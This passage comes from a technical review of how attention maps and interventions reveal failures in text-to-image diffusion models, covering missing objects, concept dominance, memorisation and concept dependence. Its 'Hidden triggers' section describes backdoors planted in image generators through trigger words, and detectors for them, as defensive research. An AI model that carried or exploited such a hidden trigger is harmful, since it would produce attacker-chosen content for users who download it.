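Pairing values by occupation can make a comparison much more precise. FairDiffusion raised the average overlap by only 0.03, while the overlap for individual occupations ranges from 0.175 for mechanics to 0.487 for athletes. If we treat the two sets of 20 values as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 0.025, and the increase could easily be chance. But the overlap rose in 19 of the 20 occupations, and subtracting within each occupation reduces the standard error to about 0.004, which makes the increase very hard to attribute to chance. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that FairDiffusion strengthened a stereotype. The method adds gender words to the prompt, and a face generated from such a prompt may simply match the gender word better.

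The level of the overlap is harder to interpret than the change. Two random masks that each cover 30 per cent of a picture share 9 per cent and together cover 51 per cent, which gives an overlap of about 0.18. Real maps of unrelated words would overlap more than this, because both tend to fall on the main subject, and here the prompt specifies a face. In a check with the word "race", Chakraborty and colleagues found an overlap of 0.40 with "ethnicity" and 0.25 even with "language". If the baseline for gender is similar, well over half of the 0.363 could arise simply because both maps fall on the only face in the picture.

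## Vulnerable regions found by comparing probe and normal samples

A difference between two sets of maps doesn't mean that either set of pictures is worse. To find out where a model fails, someone has to look for failures in the pictures themselves. As a working definition, a vulnerable region is a part of the image that fails more often in probe samples than in matched normal samples. For a part R, such as the hands, the difference is

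V(R) = P(R fails | probe) − P(R fails | normal)

A person or a trained detector decides whether the part has failed, using the same criterion for both sets. In the invented guitar example, the results for 100 pictures of each kind might look like this:

| Part of the picture | Malformed with a guitar | Malformed with a table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Face | 6 | 5 | 1 |
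| Lettering in the background | 85 | 84 | 1 |

Only the hands are a vulnerable region, because they fail more often with a guitar than without one. The lettering fails far more often than the hands, but it does so with or without a guitar, so it is a general weakness of the model. Vulnerability depends on the probe condition, so a different condition could give a different list of vulnerable regions.

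Several other kinds of region are easy to mistake for a vulnerable one. The guitar may have the brightest word map in the picture and still be drawn without flaws. A flaw activation map marks whatever raised a classifier's score for "fake", which may be a texture that no one would call a failure. A six-fingered hand in a single picture may be due to chance, since 12 of the normal pictures also had malformed hands.

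Attention and gradients aren't part of the definition of a vulnerable region. Maps are useful if they help to find these regions, predict them before the picture is finished, or explain them. They can't help in the same way when an object, such as a frog, is missing from the picture, because there is no outline to find. Omissions are among the most common failures of these models, so most comparisons of maps flag a prompt or a word instead of a place in the picture.

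### Similar nouns

Tang and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion 2.0 tends to draw only one of the two animals when prompted with "a giraffe and a zebra". To test whether similar nouns cause this, they chose 28 COCO object classes that each share a parent category with at least one other class, as giraffes and zebras do. They generated 1,000 images from prompts that joined two of these nouns with "and". About half of the prompts paired nouns from the same category, and the rest paired unrelated ones, such as a cake and a bus. Three annotators per image then marked which of the 28 objects they could find.

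Both objects appeared in 52 per cent of the pictures for pairs of similar nouns and 61 per cent of those for unrelated pairs. The difference is statistically significant, but the model also failed in 39 per cent of the pictures for unrelated pairs, so similarity accounts for only a small part of the failures.

The word maps differed more clearly. Their average intersection over union was 0.467 for similar nouns and 0.229 for unrelated ones. The first figure is high only for prompts of this two-noun form, since unrelated words in ordinary captions overlap about as much. Pictures with more overlap were much less often correct. Depending on the type of pair, 71.7 to 77.5 per cent were correct when the overlap was at most 0.4, compared with 9.8 to 36 per cent when it was at least 0.6.

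Tang and colleagues interpret this overlap as entanglement between the two objects, but it could also result from the failure itself. If the image contains only a giraffe, the map for "zebra" may fall on the giraffe because it is the most similar object there. The maps cover all denoising steps, including those after the image is set to show only one animal, so they can't show whether the overlap or the failure came first. In either case, the overlap flags a pair of words but doesn't locate a region that fails.

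### Adjectives that spread

The same study examined the wide attention maps of adjectives more closely. One prompt was "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", and the researchers replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and then "wooden". They reused the attention maps from the "rusty" version for the other two, which keeps the layout the same. The shed was dirty in the "rusty" image, grey in the "metallic" one and wooden in the "wooden" one. In another set, a "bumpy" ball rolled over rugged ground, a "smooth" one over flatter ground and a "spiky" one over blades of grass.

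This comes closer to locating a region, because the background is a definite part of the picture and the prompt says how the shed should look. But the researchers show only individual examples and don't report how often the background changes. To call the shed a vulnerable region, they would need to generate images from many seeds, with this prompt and with a normal prompt that leaves out the adjective, and count the dirty sheds in each set. For colours, they suggest cropping out a green car and measuring how much extra green appears around it. They also point out that spreading isn't always unwanted, since a rusty shovel may well belong in a rusty place.

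The wide map of "rusty" may be only part of the explanation. All three pictures used the same attention maps, so the differences between the sheds must come from the text vectors that those maps distribute. "Shed" comes after the adjective, so its CLIP vector can include some of the adjective's meaning. The rust could therefore reach the background through the word "shed".

### Missing objects

In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) call the omission of a requested object catastrophic neglect. Given the prompt "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", for example, Stable Diffusion drew only the bowl. They attribute this to the fact that nothing in the model ensures that every token gets substantial attention from at least one patch of the image.

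Their method tries to correct this while the model is generating the picture:

1. Average the 16 × 16 attention maps over layers and heads, drop the start token and apply the softmax again to the remaining tokens.
2. Smooth the map of each object word, so that one isolated bright patch doesn't count as an object.
3. Compute the loss 1 − max(A_s) for each object word s, where A_s is its smoothed map.
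4. Take the largest loss, L, and shift the latent slightly in the direction that reduces it: z′ = z − α∇L.

If the smoothed maps of "cat" and "frog" peak at 0.7 and 0.2, the losses are 0.3 and 0.8, so the shift mainly strengthens attention to "frog". The method applies the shift in the first 25 of 50 steps, because later steps hardly move objects. At three of these steps, it repeats the shift until the weakest word's peak reaches a minimum, which is 0.05 at the first, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third. In the published examples, applying the method with the same seed makes missing objects appear.

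Chefer and colleagues also warn against trusting the map of a missing object. In a picture with a cat but no frog, the map of "cat" was in the right place, while the map of "frog" highlighted irrelevant areas. DAAM would still draw a "frog region" for this picture, as it does for any word in the prompt. An investigator could easily conclude that the frog should have been there, but the map is no evidence of that. The method detects that a word was neglected but does not locate the failure in the image.

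A bright map doesn't prove that the model drew the whole object either. Chefer and colleagues added the smoothing because a patch can respond strongly to a word when the model has drawn only part of the object, such as an animal's silhouette.

### When one concept crowds out another

Two nouns can also compete when they have little in common. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, give the example of "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for which Stable Diffusion consistently draws the castle and rarely the coaster. They suspect the cause is the training images, in which photographs of this castle look much alike while coasters vary in shape, colour and material. The model may therefore learn a more rigid picture of the castle.

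To measure dominance, they asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, five yes-or-no questions about each concept. With C₁ "yes" answers for the castle and C₂ for the coaster, the score is

100 · C₁(5 − C₂) / 25

A picture with five "yes" answers for the castle and one for the coaster scores 80. Jeong and Lee collected 300 prompts that each pair an artist, landmark or fictional character with an everyday object. For each prompt, at least 7 of 10 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored above 36. They compared these with 300 balanced prompts, for which both concepts appeared. Seventeen people checked 300 pictures, and the majority agreed with Qwen2.5-VL on 85 per cent of the pictures from the first set and 90 per cent of the balanced ones.

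Because the researchers chose both sets by their results, the first set was bound to have a high failure rate. The comparison can show how attention differs between failures and successes, but not how often a landmark crowds out an object. The same prompts also failed in models not used in the selection, which is more informative. The average score was above 36 for 85 per cent of the prompts in Stable Diffusion XL and 67 per cent in PixArt, a diffusion transformer.

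Their best evidence about the cause comes from fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to learn new concepts with names such as "sks castle", where "sks" is a token with no established meaning. They trained each version on 120 pictures, using one of five levels of similarity among the pictures. They then combined each concept with other objects in 100 prompts and generated ten pictures per prompt. For all three concepts, dominance tended to increase as the training pictures became more alike. This experiment changed the suspected cause directly, but fine-tuning on 120 pictures may not closely resemble the original training on a huge collection.

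The attention maps suggest that the imbalance begins early. For each layer, Jeong and Lee averaged the attention over heads and image locations, which leaves one weight per token, and computed

focus = (highest weight − mean of the other weights) / (H / log₂ N + ε)

where H is the entropy of the weights over the N tokens and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means that one token stands out. At the first denoising step, the focus was clearly higher for the dominance prompts than for the balanced ones in the coarse layers near the middle of the U-Net. The token with the highest weight belonged to the dominant concept in 253 of 300 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in only 162 of 300 in version 2.1. The early peak is therefore a much less reliable sign of the winner in the newer version.

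The losing word can also receive strong attention early on. In "The Colosseum Rome Italy Carry-all Pouch", "pouch" did so at the first step, but the area where it was the leading token shrank rapidly over the next ten steps, and no pouch appeared in the final picture. This example shows where a word lost its lead, but the study as a whole flags prompts and tokens rather than regions.

Jeong and Lee also tried to undo the failure by disabling attention heads one at a time. They multiplied a head's scores by 0.00001 before the softmax, which makes its attention almost equal for all tokens. Disabling at least one head on its own reduced the dominance for 45 per cent of the prompts in version 1.4 and 12 per cent in version 2.1. For prompts that make the model copy a training image, the figure was 78 per cent. They conclude that dominance depends on many heads and copying on a few. The contrast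 is suggestive, but they used a different criterion for success in each case, and counted a prompt as a success if disabling any one of the many heads worked. In version 1.4, disabling two or three heads together mostly damaged the pictures without reducing the dominance much further.

### Predicting failures from early maps

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) use early attention maps to predict how good a picture will be. They train a small convolutional network that takes the step number and the maps of the prompt's words. "Probe" here means this network, not a probe sample. The network learned to predict the score of ImageReward, a model of human preferences, from pictures generated from 15,000 COCO captions, and was tested on 5,000 other captions. The generators ran for 25 steps.

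The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, followed by the AUC. The AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random good picture above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Generator | After step 1 | After step 5 | After step 10 | After step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.89 |
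| FLUX.1 | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.86 |

Most of the improvement comes between steps 1 and 5, and accuracy stops rising after step 10. The paper's introduction reports a rank correlation above 0.8, but the highest value in these results is 0.79. The AUC of 0.53 in the first column is also odd, since a rank correlation of 0.49 would normally go with a much higher AUC.

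Part of this accuracy may come from recognising difficult prompts. A caption with six objects tends to produce both scattered attention and a worse picture, whatever the seed. A predictor could rank pictures from different captions well yet fail to distinguish good seeds from bad ones. Cui and colleagues' test of seed selection better separates the effects of prompt and seed because it holds the prompt fixed. Choosing the most promising of ten seeds after a few steps raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82 in Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 in FLUX. The maps therefore contain some information about the individual picture, though apparently less than the correlations suggest.

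The predictor gives one score for the whole picture and doesn't locate a failure, but the maps behind it are more specific. For a prompt about a child surrounded by building blocks, FLUX left out the blocks. The early map of the phrase for the blocks was spread thinly over the picture, while words whose objects appeared had compact maps.

In the same picture, one word can easily receive too much of the attention, as Jeong and Lee found in failed pictures, while a neglected word has no clear place in the image, as Cui and colleagues found. The findings are compatible because Jeong and Lee measured how concentrated attention was across tokens, whereas Cui and colleagues measured how concentrated each word's attention was within the image.

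It is unclear whether diffuse attention causes an object to go missing, because Cui and colleagues show only a correlation. The maps come before the finished picture, but its layout forms in the same early steps. A map can be diffuse because nothing in the latent resembles building blocks yet, in which case it reflects a failure already under way. Predictions are poor after step 1 and much better after step 5, which fits this explanation but would also fit attention having a causal effect that builds up over several steps.

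Attend-and-Excite provides some evidence for a causal role, because objects appear when it increases attention to their words. But it increases attention by changing the latent, and a latent that contains the beginnings of a frog will produce more attention to "frog" anyway. Park and colleagues' work on attention heads gives clearer evidence, since reversing the attention in selected heads made a sofa disappear. This shows that a change in attention is enough to remove an object, but not that natural omissions happen this way. A direct test would keep the latent fixed at an early step, spread out one word's attention map, and measure whether its object goes missing more often than when another word's map is spread out.

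### Memorised pictures

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce images from their training data, which raises copyright and privacy problems. Some prompts trigger this repeatedly, so they are a natural choice for probe samples, with other prompts as normal samples.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, compared known memorised prompts with 500 prompts written by GPT-4. They averaged the attention to each token i over all layers, heads and image locations to get a_i, and computed the entropy at each denoising step:

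E = −Σ_i a_i ln a_i

This entropy measures how attention is spread over the tokens of the prompt, whereas Xiao and Legrady's measures how it is spread over locations in the image. A high value here means that many tokens share the attention, but does not show where in the image the attention falls.

With ordinary prompts, more than 80 per cent of the attention went to the start token, and this share grew towards the end of the run, so the entropy fell. With memorised prompts, much more of the attention stayed on a few words or on the end and padding tokens, which the researchers call trigger tokens. This made the entropy higher than normal in the late steps, but it was lower at the very beginning, when the model draws on many words of an ordinary prompt.

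Ren and colleagues describe the attention in memorised samples as concentrated, but its entropy can still be higher than in ordinary samples because the start token receives less of the attention. Suppose there are three tokens, with the start token first. An ordinary prompt might have attention weights of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.39. A memorised one might have weights of (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), with an entropy of 0.94, even though half of its attention is on one meaningful token.

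A detector that combines this entropy with a similar measure for the end and padding tokens, both taken from the last fifth of the steps, reached an AUC above 0.999 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.978 in version 2.0. A simpler detector that used only the first step and the fourth attention layer reached 0.993 in version 1.4 and 0.997 in version 2.0. The researchers picked that layer because it separated the two sets well in version 1.4, so the version 2.0 result is the better test of the simpler detector.

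These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the memorised prompts are captions from the training data, while a language model wrote the others. The two sets probably also differ in style and length, and either difference could affect how attention is spread across the tokens. Non-memorised captions from the same training data would be a closer match.

However, an intervention supports the main claim. Ren and colleagues repeatedly generated pictures with the same seeds while masking more and more tokens, starting with those that received the least attention. Ordinary pictures soon changed, but memorised ones stayed almost the same until more than 60 per cent of the tokens were masked, and changed quickly only after 90 per cent. The few tokens with the most attention were therefore nearly sufficient to reproduce the memorised picture. Masking the end and padding tokens and slightly strengthening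 the start token reduced the average similarity to the training images from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3.

The methods above flag prompts, but a picture can also copy just part of a training image. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the copied part using the end token's attention map at the last denoising step. This map is normally dark apart from thin edges and scattered points, but in memorised pictures they found large bright areas that seemed to coincide with the copied region. They named this pattern the bright ending.

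The test used 16 pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of 300 memorised and 300 other prompts, 9,600 in total. Attention to the end token was close to zero for ordinary pictures, clearly higher for partial copies and highest for complete copies. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that attention to the end and padding tokens fades more slowly in memorised samples.

This is the only method discussed so far that was designed to locate a failure within a picture, in this case copying. The evidence that it finds the right location is mostly indirect. Chen and colleagues show the maps next to the training images, and readers can see that the two correspond. But they don't report how much the maps overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the copied parts, as Tang and colleagues did for objects.

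Their main quantitative test uses the map to improve an existing detector. That detector averages the size of the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, which is usually larger for memorised pictures. Chen and colleagues weight the difference by the bright-ending map m before measuring it:

LD = (1/T) Σ_t ‖(ε_t(prompt) − ε_t(empty)) ⊙ m‖ / mean(m)

If m marks the copied part, the rest of the picture should have less influence on the result. The table shows the share of partial copies that each version caught when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other pictures:

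| Denoising steps in the average | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 56.0% | 92.6% |

The map helped in every case, while results for complete copies hardly changed, as one would expect if it marks the right area. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the largest gain came at 50 steps, where the original detector did unusually badly, and at 10 steps the map added only about three points. The map comes from the last denoising step, so even the one-step version can't run until the image is finished.

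In a separate test of recognising copies by comparison with the training image, adding plain pixel distance to the standard similarity score raised the F1 score for partial copies from 0.940 to 0.991. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found. Weighting the distance by the map raised F1 only slightly further, to 0.995, so the map contributed little to the improvement.

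Pixel-by-pixel averaging suits some partial copies. Some prompts reproduce a template shared by many training images, such as the same product photograph with different patterns, so the copied and new parts stay in the same places from picture to picture. Averaging the bright-ending maps over many seeds should then give a clear region, which it would not do for a frog that could appear anywhere in the picture.

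### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training or weights. The model works normally unless the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word, which makes it produce content the attacker chose. Backdoors are a risk for people who download models from public platforms. They also allow well-matched comparisons, because researchers can add the trigger to an ordinary prompt and change nothing else.

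Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, made such a comparison with 3,000 benign and 3,000 triggered samples. In a benign sample, each word has its own map. In a triggered one, the maps of the other words come to resemble that of the trigger, which the researchers call assimilation. Their simpler detector measures how much the L word maps M_i of a prompt differ from their average M̄:

F = (1/L) Σ_i ‖M_i − M̄‖

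Suppose two words have the maps (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) over two patches. Their average is (0.5, 0.5) and F is 0.42. If both words had the same map, F would be 0. The detector flags a sample when F is below 2.5 on the scale of the real maps. A second detector reduces each map to 20 numbers, calculates how those numbers vary together across the words, and passes the result to a linear classifier.

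The researchers tested both on another 3,000 benign and 3,000 triggered samples, with triggers and target content that they had not used before. The F1 scores, in per cent, were as follows:

| Detector | Backdoor in the text encoder | Backdoor in the denoiser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the average map | 95.0 | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Covariance of the maps | 90.8 | 86.9 | 88.9 |

Testing on new triggers makes these results more convincing than testing on a split of the same data would. But for backdoors in the denoiser, about a third of the samples that the simpler detector flagged were harmless. Triggers would be much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set where half the samples contain one, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of the warnings.

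T2IShield then searches for the trigger. It splits a suspicious prompt in half, generates an image from each half and keeps the half whose image still resembles the original image. Repeating this narrows the search to a single token, with an F1 score of 86.4 per cent. The procedure starts from spatial maps, but it locates the trigger in the prompt rather than a region in the image.

The same team later looked at how the maps change over time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured how far each token's map moves between successive denoising steps, and subtracted the average movement of the other tokens from that of the end token:

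Σ_t ( ‖M_end^(t+1) − M_end^t‖ − mean_i ‖M_i^(t+1) − M_i^t‖ )

The result was mostly positive in benign samples, because attention moves away from the end token as the picture takes shape, and mostly negative in triggered samples. The comparison used 5,700 samples of each kind and covered five types of backdoor. A more elaborate version treats the maps as connected points in a network, so that changes in one can affect the others. The approach reached an average F1 score of 79.5 per cent and an AUC of 0.877, compared with 41.5 per cent and 0.800 for the best earlier results on the same five types.

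The score of 79.5 is lower than T2IShield's 88.9, but the T2IShield study covered only two types of backdoor. Older detectors score low on the wider set, which suggests that the wider set is much harder. Attention signatures can weaken as backdoors change, so a good result on known types is limited evidence that a detector will work on new ones.

The dynamic detector flags a sample but does not locate a vulnerable region. The signature it looks for resembles that of memorised prompts, in which attention stays on the end token for unusually long. In both cases the model has probably learned a rigid link between a piece of text and a particular result, so the detector might sometimes flag a harmless but overused caption. Comparing the generated images would help distinguish the two cases. If the planted content is a small mark in one corner, images generated from the same prompts with and without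 the trigger will differ far more consistently in that corner than anywhere else. That corner is a vulnerable region in the strict sense, whether or not an attention map shows it.

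## Concept dependence and how to test it

Comparing pictures from the same prompt with and without a hidden trigger shows what the trigger does, wherever the attention goes. The same comparison works for ordinary words. As a working definition, concept dependence is how often a concept appears when the prompt contains its word, minus how often it appears when the prompt lacks the word, other things equal:

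CD = P(concept appears | prompt with the word) − P(concept appears | prompt without the word)

Suppose a model generates pictures from the prompts "a portrait of a pirate with an eyepatch" and "a portrait of a pirate", using the same 100 seeds for each. If it draws an eyepatch in 90 pictures from the first prompt and 60 from the second, the concept dependence is 0.30. This result would be the same even if the word map of "eyepatch" showed a crisp patch over one eye in all 90 pictures. A word map describes a run in which the word was present, so it has no information about what the model would have drawn without it.

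Both rates are worth reporting along with the difference. A dependence of 0.02 could come from rates of 95 and 93 per cent, which would mean the word is unnecessary, or from 3 and 1 per cent, which would mean the model can hardly draw the concept.

### The word, the rest of the prompt and the seed

Because both prompts use the same seeds, the results can be sorted by what happened to each seed:

| | Eyepatch without the word | No eyepatch without the word |
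|---|---|---|
| Eyepatch with the word | 58 | 32 |
| No eyepatch with the word | 2 | 8 |

For 58 seeds the pirate has an eyepatch with or without the word in the prompt, and for 8 he never has one. Adding the word adds an eyepatch for 32 seeds and removes it for the other 2, which can happen because almost any edit rearranges the picture. A researcher who tried only one seed could conclude that the word was essential, irrelevant or harmful. With all 100 pairs, the standard error of the difference is √(34 − 30²/100)/100 = 0.05, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.40.

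Dependence also varies with the rest of the prompt. If we replace the pirate with a dentist, the model might draw an eyepatch in 85 of 100 pictures when the prompt includes "eyepatch" and in 1 of 100 when it doesn't, a dependence of 0.84. The rate without the word shows how much the rest of the prompt contributes. It is 60 per cent for the pirate and 1 per cent for the dentist, because "pirate" already suggests an eyepatch. A dependence score therefore applies to a word in a particular prompt, and a general claim about "eyepatch" would need an average over many prompts.

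Real models often add things that aren't in the prompt. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) mentions glasses on faces the prompt doesn't describe, and mountains that Stable Diffusion 2.1 adds to "a realistic photo of a landscape". The ties that appeared mostly in pictures of men are another example.

A person or a detector also has to judge whether the concept is in each picture, and errors usually make the dependence look smaller. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of eyepatches but also reports an eyepatch in 10 per cent of the pictures that have none. It would then measure true rates of 90 and 60 per cent as 82 and 58 per cent, and the measured dependence would be 0.24 instead of 0.30.

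### Deleting or replacing the word

Deleting a word is the simplest intervention, but it can leave an ungrammatical prompt. Deleting "apple" from "a red apple on a wooden table" leaves "a red on a wooden table", which still hints at the fruit. Deletion also shortens the prompt, and the remaining tokens share the attention that "apple" would have received.

Replacing the word with a neutral one, such as "object", keeps the grammar and the length. However, the model now has to draw some object, and may draw it in place of an apple that it would otherwise have added. A competing word such as "pear" makes apples even rarer. The measured dependence therefore varies with the replacement word, and will usually be higher with "pear" than with "object".

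One advantage of deleting "apple" over blocking attention to it inside the model is that deletion also removes any traces of the word from the text vectors of later words, such as "table".

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, combine deletion with attention maps. They record Stable Diffusion's cross-attention as it generates a picture and make a map for each token. Then they remove one word at a time and regenerate the picture with the same seed. For each attention head, a "spike score" measures how far the distribution of the tokens' contributions diverges between the two runs. A high score means the head reacted strongly to the loss of the word. Maliha and Hougen report systematic patterns in how heads specialise across the denoising steps.

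Scores of this kind need a baseline, because deleting a word changes the attention distribution even if the logits for the other words stay the same. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the start token, 0.3 to "pirate" and 0.2 to "eyepatch". If we delete "eyepatch" and leave the other logits unchanged, the softmax raises the remaining weights to 0.625 and 0.375. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, is then ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. If "eyepatch" had received only 0.05 of the attention, the divergence would be about 0.05. Without a correction, such a score partly measures how much attention the word had before it was deleted. Deleting an unimportant word with a similar weight would show how much of the score is due to this effect.

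A spike score and a dependence score also measure different outcomes. The spike score shows which heads changed, whether or not the eyepatch disappeared. In the invented example, deleting the word would probably change the attention for all 100 seeds, but it removes the eyepatch for only 32.

### Changing the model's internal signals

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and change the signals inside the model. *DreamReader* lets them scale, zero or corrupt the activity of a chosen module at chosen denoising steps, and saves the altered images for comparison. Such tests can show which parts of the model a concept depends on, while deleting the word from the prompt measures the combined effect of all the ways it influences the image.

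In one demonstration, the toolkit adds spectacles to images whose prompts don't mention them. *DreamReader* learned a small adjustment to the cross-attention signals of a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL from about 1,000 pairs of prompts with and without spectacles. For "a photo of Simba", spectacles appeared when the adjustment was applied to the first half of the U-Net, while for "a photo of Jack Sparrow" the second half worked best. The adjustment didn't work well on some other prompts. The test covers only a few prompts, but it suggests that the best place to intervene on a concept depends on the rest of the picture.

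Attention weights don't measure how a word's value vector changes the image features. That effect depends on the layer's value and output matrices. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues found that concepts occupy a small number of directions in these matrices, spread across the heads. Intervening on those directions could remove an eyepatch without changing the attention weights in the same layer. The word map might then change only in later layers and steps, as the image features changed.

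### Changing the prompt partway through

The word can also be added partway through the run. Sammani and colleagues start with a base prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switch at a chosen denoising step to "a realistic photo of an old person", and let the model finish. A vision-language model then answers yes or no to whether the concept is in the picture. The share of "yes" answers over 100 seeds is the concept insertion success for that step, and repeating the test at every step gives a curve.

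Sammani and colleagues number the position in the run from 1, pure noise, to 0, the finished picture. A switch at 1 is the same as using the full prompt from the start. The success rate there can still differ from the first term of the concept dependence, because the researchers discard seeds for which the concept already appears under the base prompt. If too few seeds remain, they also steer the base picture away from the concept. In the pirate example, filtering would leave the 40 seeds without an eyepatch under the base prompt. The word adds one for 32 of them, so the success rate would be 0.80, although the dependence is only 0.30. Filtering suits their study of when a word can still have an effect, but it removes the cases in which the word isn't needed.

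The tests covered five models and about 800 combinations of concept and context. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter the prompt early in the run. Age and gender could usually enter around the middle, and accessories even later. In Stable Diffusion XL, accessories still appeared half the time when their word entered after 59 per cent of the run, or about 24 of 40 steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the point at which a concept still appeared half the time was 47 per cent for accessories and 31 per cent for physical traits. Models trained with rectified flow, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, generally settled their concepts earlier and more abruptly.

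Context separates the pirate from the dentist, and it also affected how late a concept could be added to the prompt. Medical scrubs could be added later in a hospital than on a street, and a cat could be added to a living room later than a horse could. An unusual concept apparently has to be in the prompt while the layout is still flexible, whereas one that suits the setting can be added later.

How late a concept can enter may also depend on other words in the prompt. Sammani and colleagues inserted pairs of concepts together, and most behaved much as they did alone. But when they added "female" and "sketch" at the same time, both could enter later than either could on its own.

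These results are fairly robust to the choice of detector and wording. Four vision-language models gave closely matching curves for animals, although they could share the same mistakes. Five versions of the base prompt gave curves of the same shape but slightly different heights. Small differences in height don't matter when studying timing, but a dependence score is a difference in height, so it makes sense to average it over several wordings.

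#### Removing a word during the run

Sammani and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting with the concept's word in the prompt and then switching to the base prompt. Removal usually stopped working much earlier in the run than insertion did. They treat removal as a secondary measure because it was less stable. Their description is confusing because they define the score as the probability of successful removal but then say that low values indicate success.

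Insertion and removal differ because once the partly denoised picture contains an eyepatch, the denoiser can refine it from the picture alone. A concept can therefore depend heavily on its word in the first few steps and hardly at all afterwards. A word map summed over all steps will include attention from later steps, when deleting the word would no longer remove the object.

A late switch also keeps more of the original scene, so fewer unrelated differences affect the comparison. Sammani and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were before and after the switch, testing 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each. The similarity was 0.93 when they switched at a point with a 30 per cent chance of inserting the concept, and 0.77 at a point with a 90 per cent chance. Switching early enough for the word to have its full effect therefore causes more unrelated changes.

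#### Can maps replace the test?

Sammani and colleagues compared word maps from different switching times in Stable Diffusion XL, dividing them all by a common scale. The map was usually stronger and more compact when the word entered early enough to have a good chance of working, and weak or scattered when the switch came late. They present this as a visual impression, without measurements.

Averaging may explain part of the pattern. The maps average all the steps, including those before the switch, when the prompt didn't contain the word. If those steps count as zero, a word with a steady weight of 0.2 averages 0.16 when it is present for 32 of 40 steps and 0.08 when it is present for 16. The map for the later switch would be half as bright even if the word received the same attention at every step after it entered.

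In *SPARE*, Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026) tried to use attention maps in place of a detector to find the steps at which two concepts diverge, so that they could train a model to replace one with the other. When they switched the prompt from "green apple" to "red apple" after only five steps, the apple stayed green, but switching from "fox" to "dog" halfway through the run still produced a dog. Both results fit Sammani and colleagues' finding that colours settle early. The attention maps of the two prompts were too similar to locate these steps automatically, because the subject was near the centre in so many pictures. Mola and colleagues had to use human judgement or a trained classifier instead.

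### Mutual-information maps

The denoiser's output offers another way to map a word. In 2023 Kong and colleagues proposed mutual-information maps, which compare the noise predicted with and without the word. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another, in this case how much the word tells the model about the picture beyond what the rest of the prompt does. The calculation starts from a given picture:

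1. Add random noise to the picture, at a known level.
2. Predict the noise twice, once with the full prompt and once without the word.
3. Square the difference between the two predictions at each location.
4. Average over several draws of noise, and add up the results over all noise levels.

In symbols, the value at location j is

I_j = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂_j(full prompt) − ε̂_j(prompt without the word))²] dα

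where ε̂_j is the predicted noise at that location, α is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise, and E is the average over the draws of noise.

A squared difference can measure information because extra knowledge reduces an ideal denoiser's average squared error by the average squared difference between its predictions with and without that knowledge. Adding up these reductions over all noise levels, with the factor of one half, gives the mutual information between the word and the picture, given the rest of the prompt. Real denoisers aren't ideal, so the map is an approximation.

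Suppose that at one noise level the denoiser predicts 0.5 at a cell of the pirate's eye with the word "eyepatch" and 0.1 without it. The cell gets the squared difference, 0.4² = 0.16. If "pirate" already leads the model to expect an eyepatch, the prediction without the word might be 0.4, and the cell would get 0.01. The attention from this cell to "eyepatch" could be the same in both cases. Tang and colleagues' word map would then look the same, while the mutual-information map would be much dimmer for the pirate than for the dentist.

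In this respect, mutual-information maps come closer than attention maps to measuring concept dependence. They also don't require choosing which tokens, layers and heads to include. They include any influence a word has on the prediction through padding tokens or through the single vector that Stable Diffusion 3 makes from the whole prompt.

A mutual-information map doesn't measure how much the eyepatch depends on its word, because the map is computed from a finished picture. At low noise levels the eyepatch is already visible, so the predictions with and without the word are nearly the same, and most of the difference must come from the noisier levels. Squaring the difference also removes its sign, so a location can be bright either because the word improves the prediction there or because it leads the model to expect an object that the picture lacks. A bright area may also reflect the eyepatch's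 shape or material rather than its presence. Finding out how often an eyepatch appears without its word still requires generating pictures without the word and counting those that contain one.

### Asking a model to forget a concept

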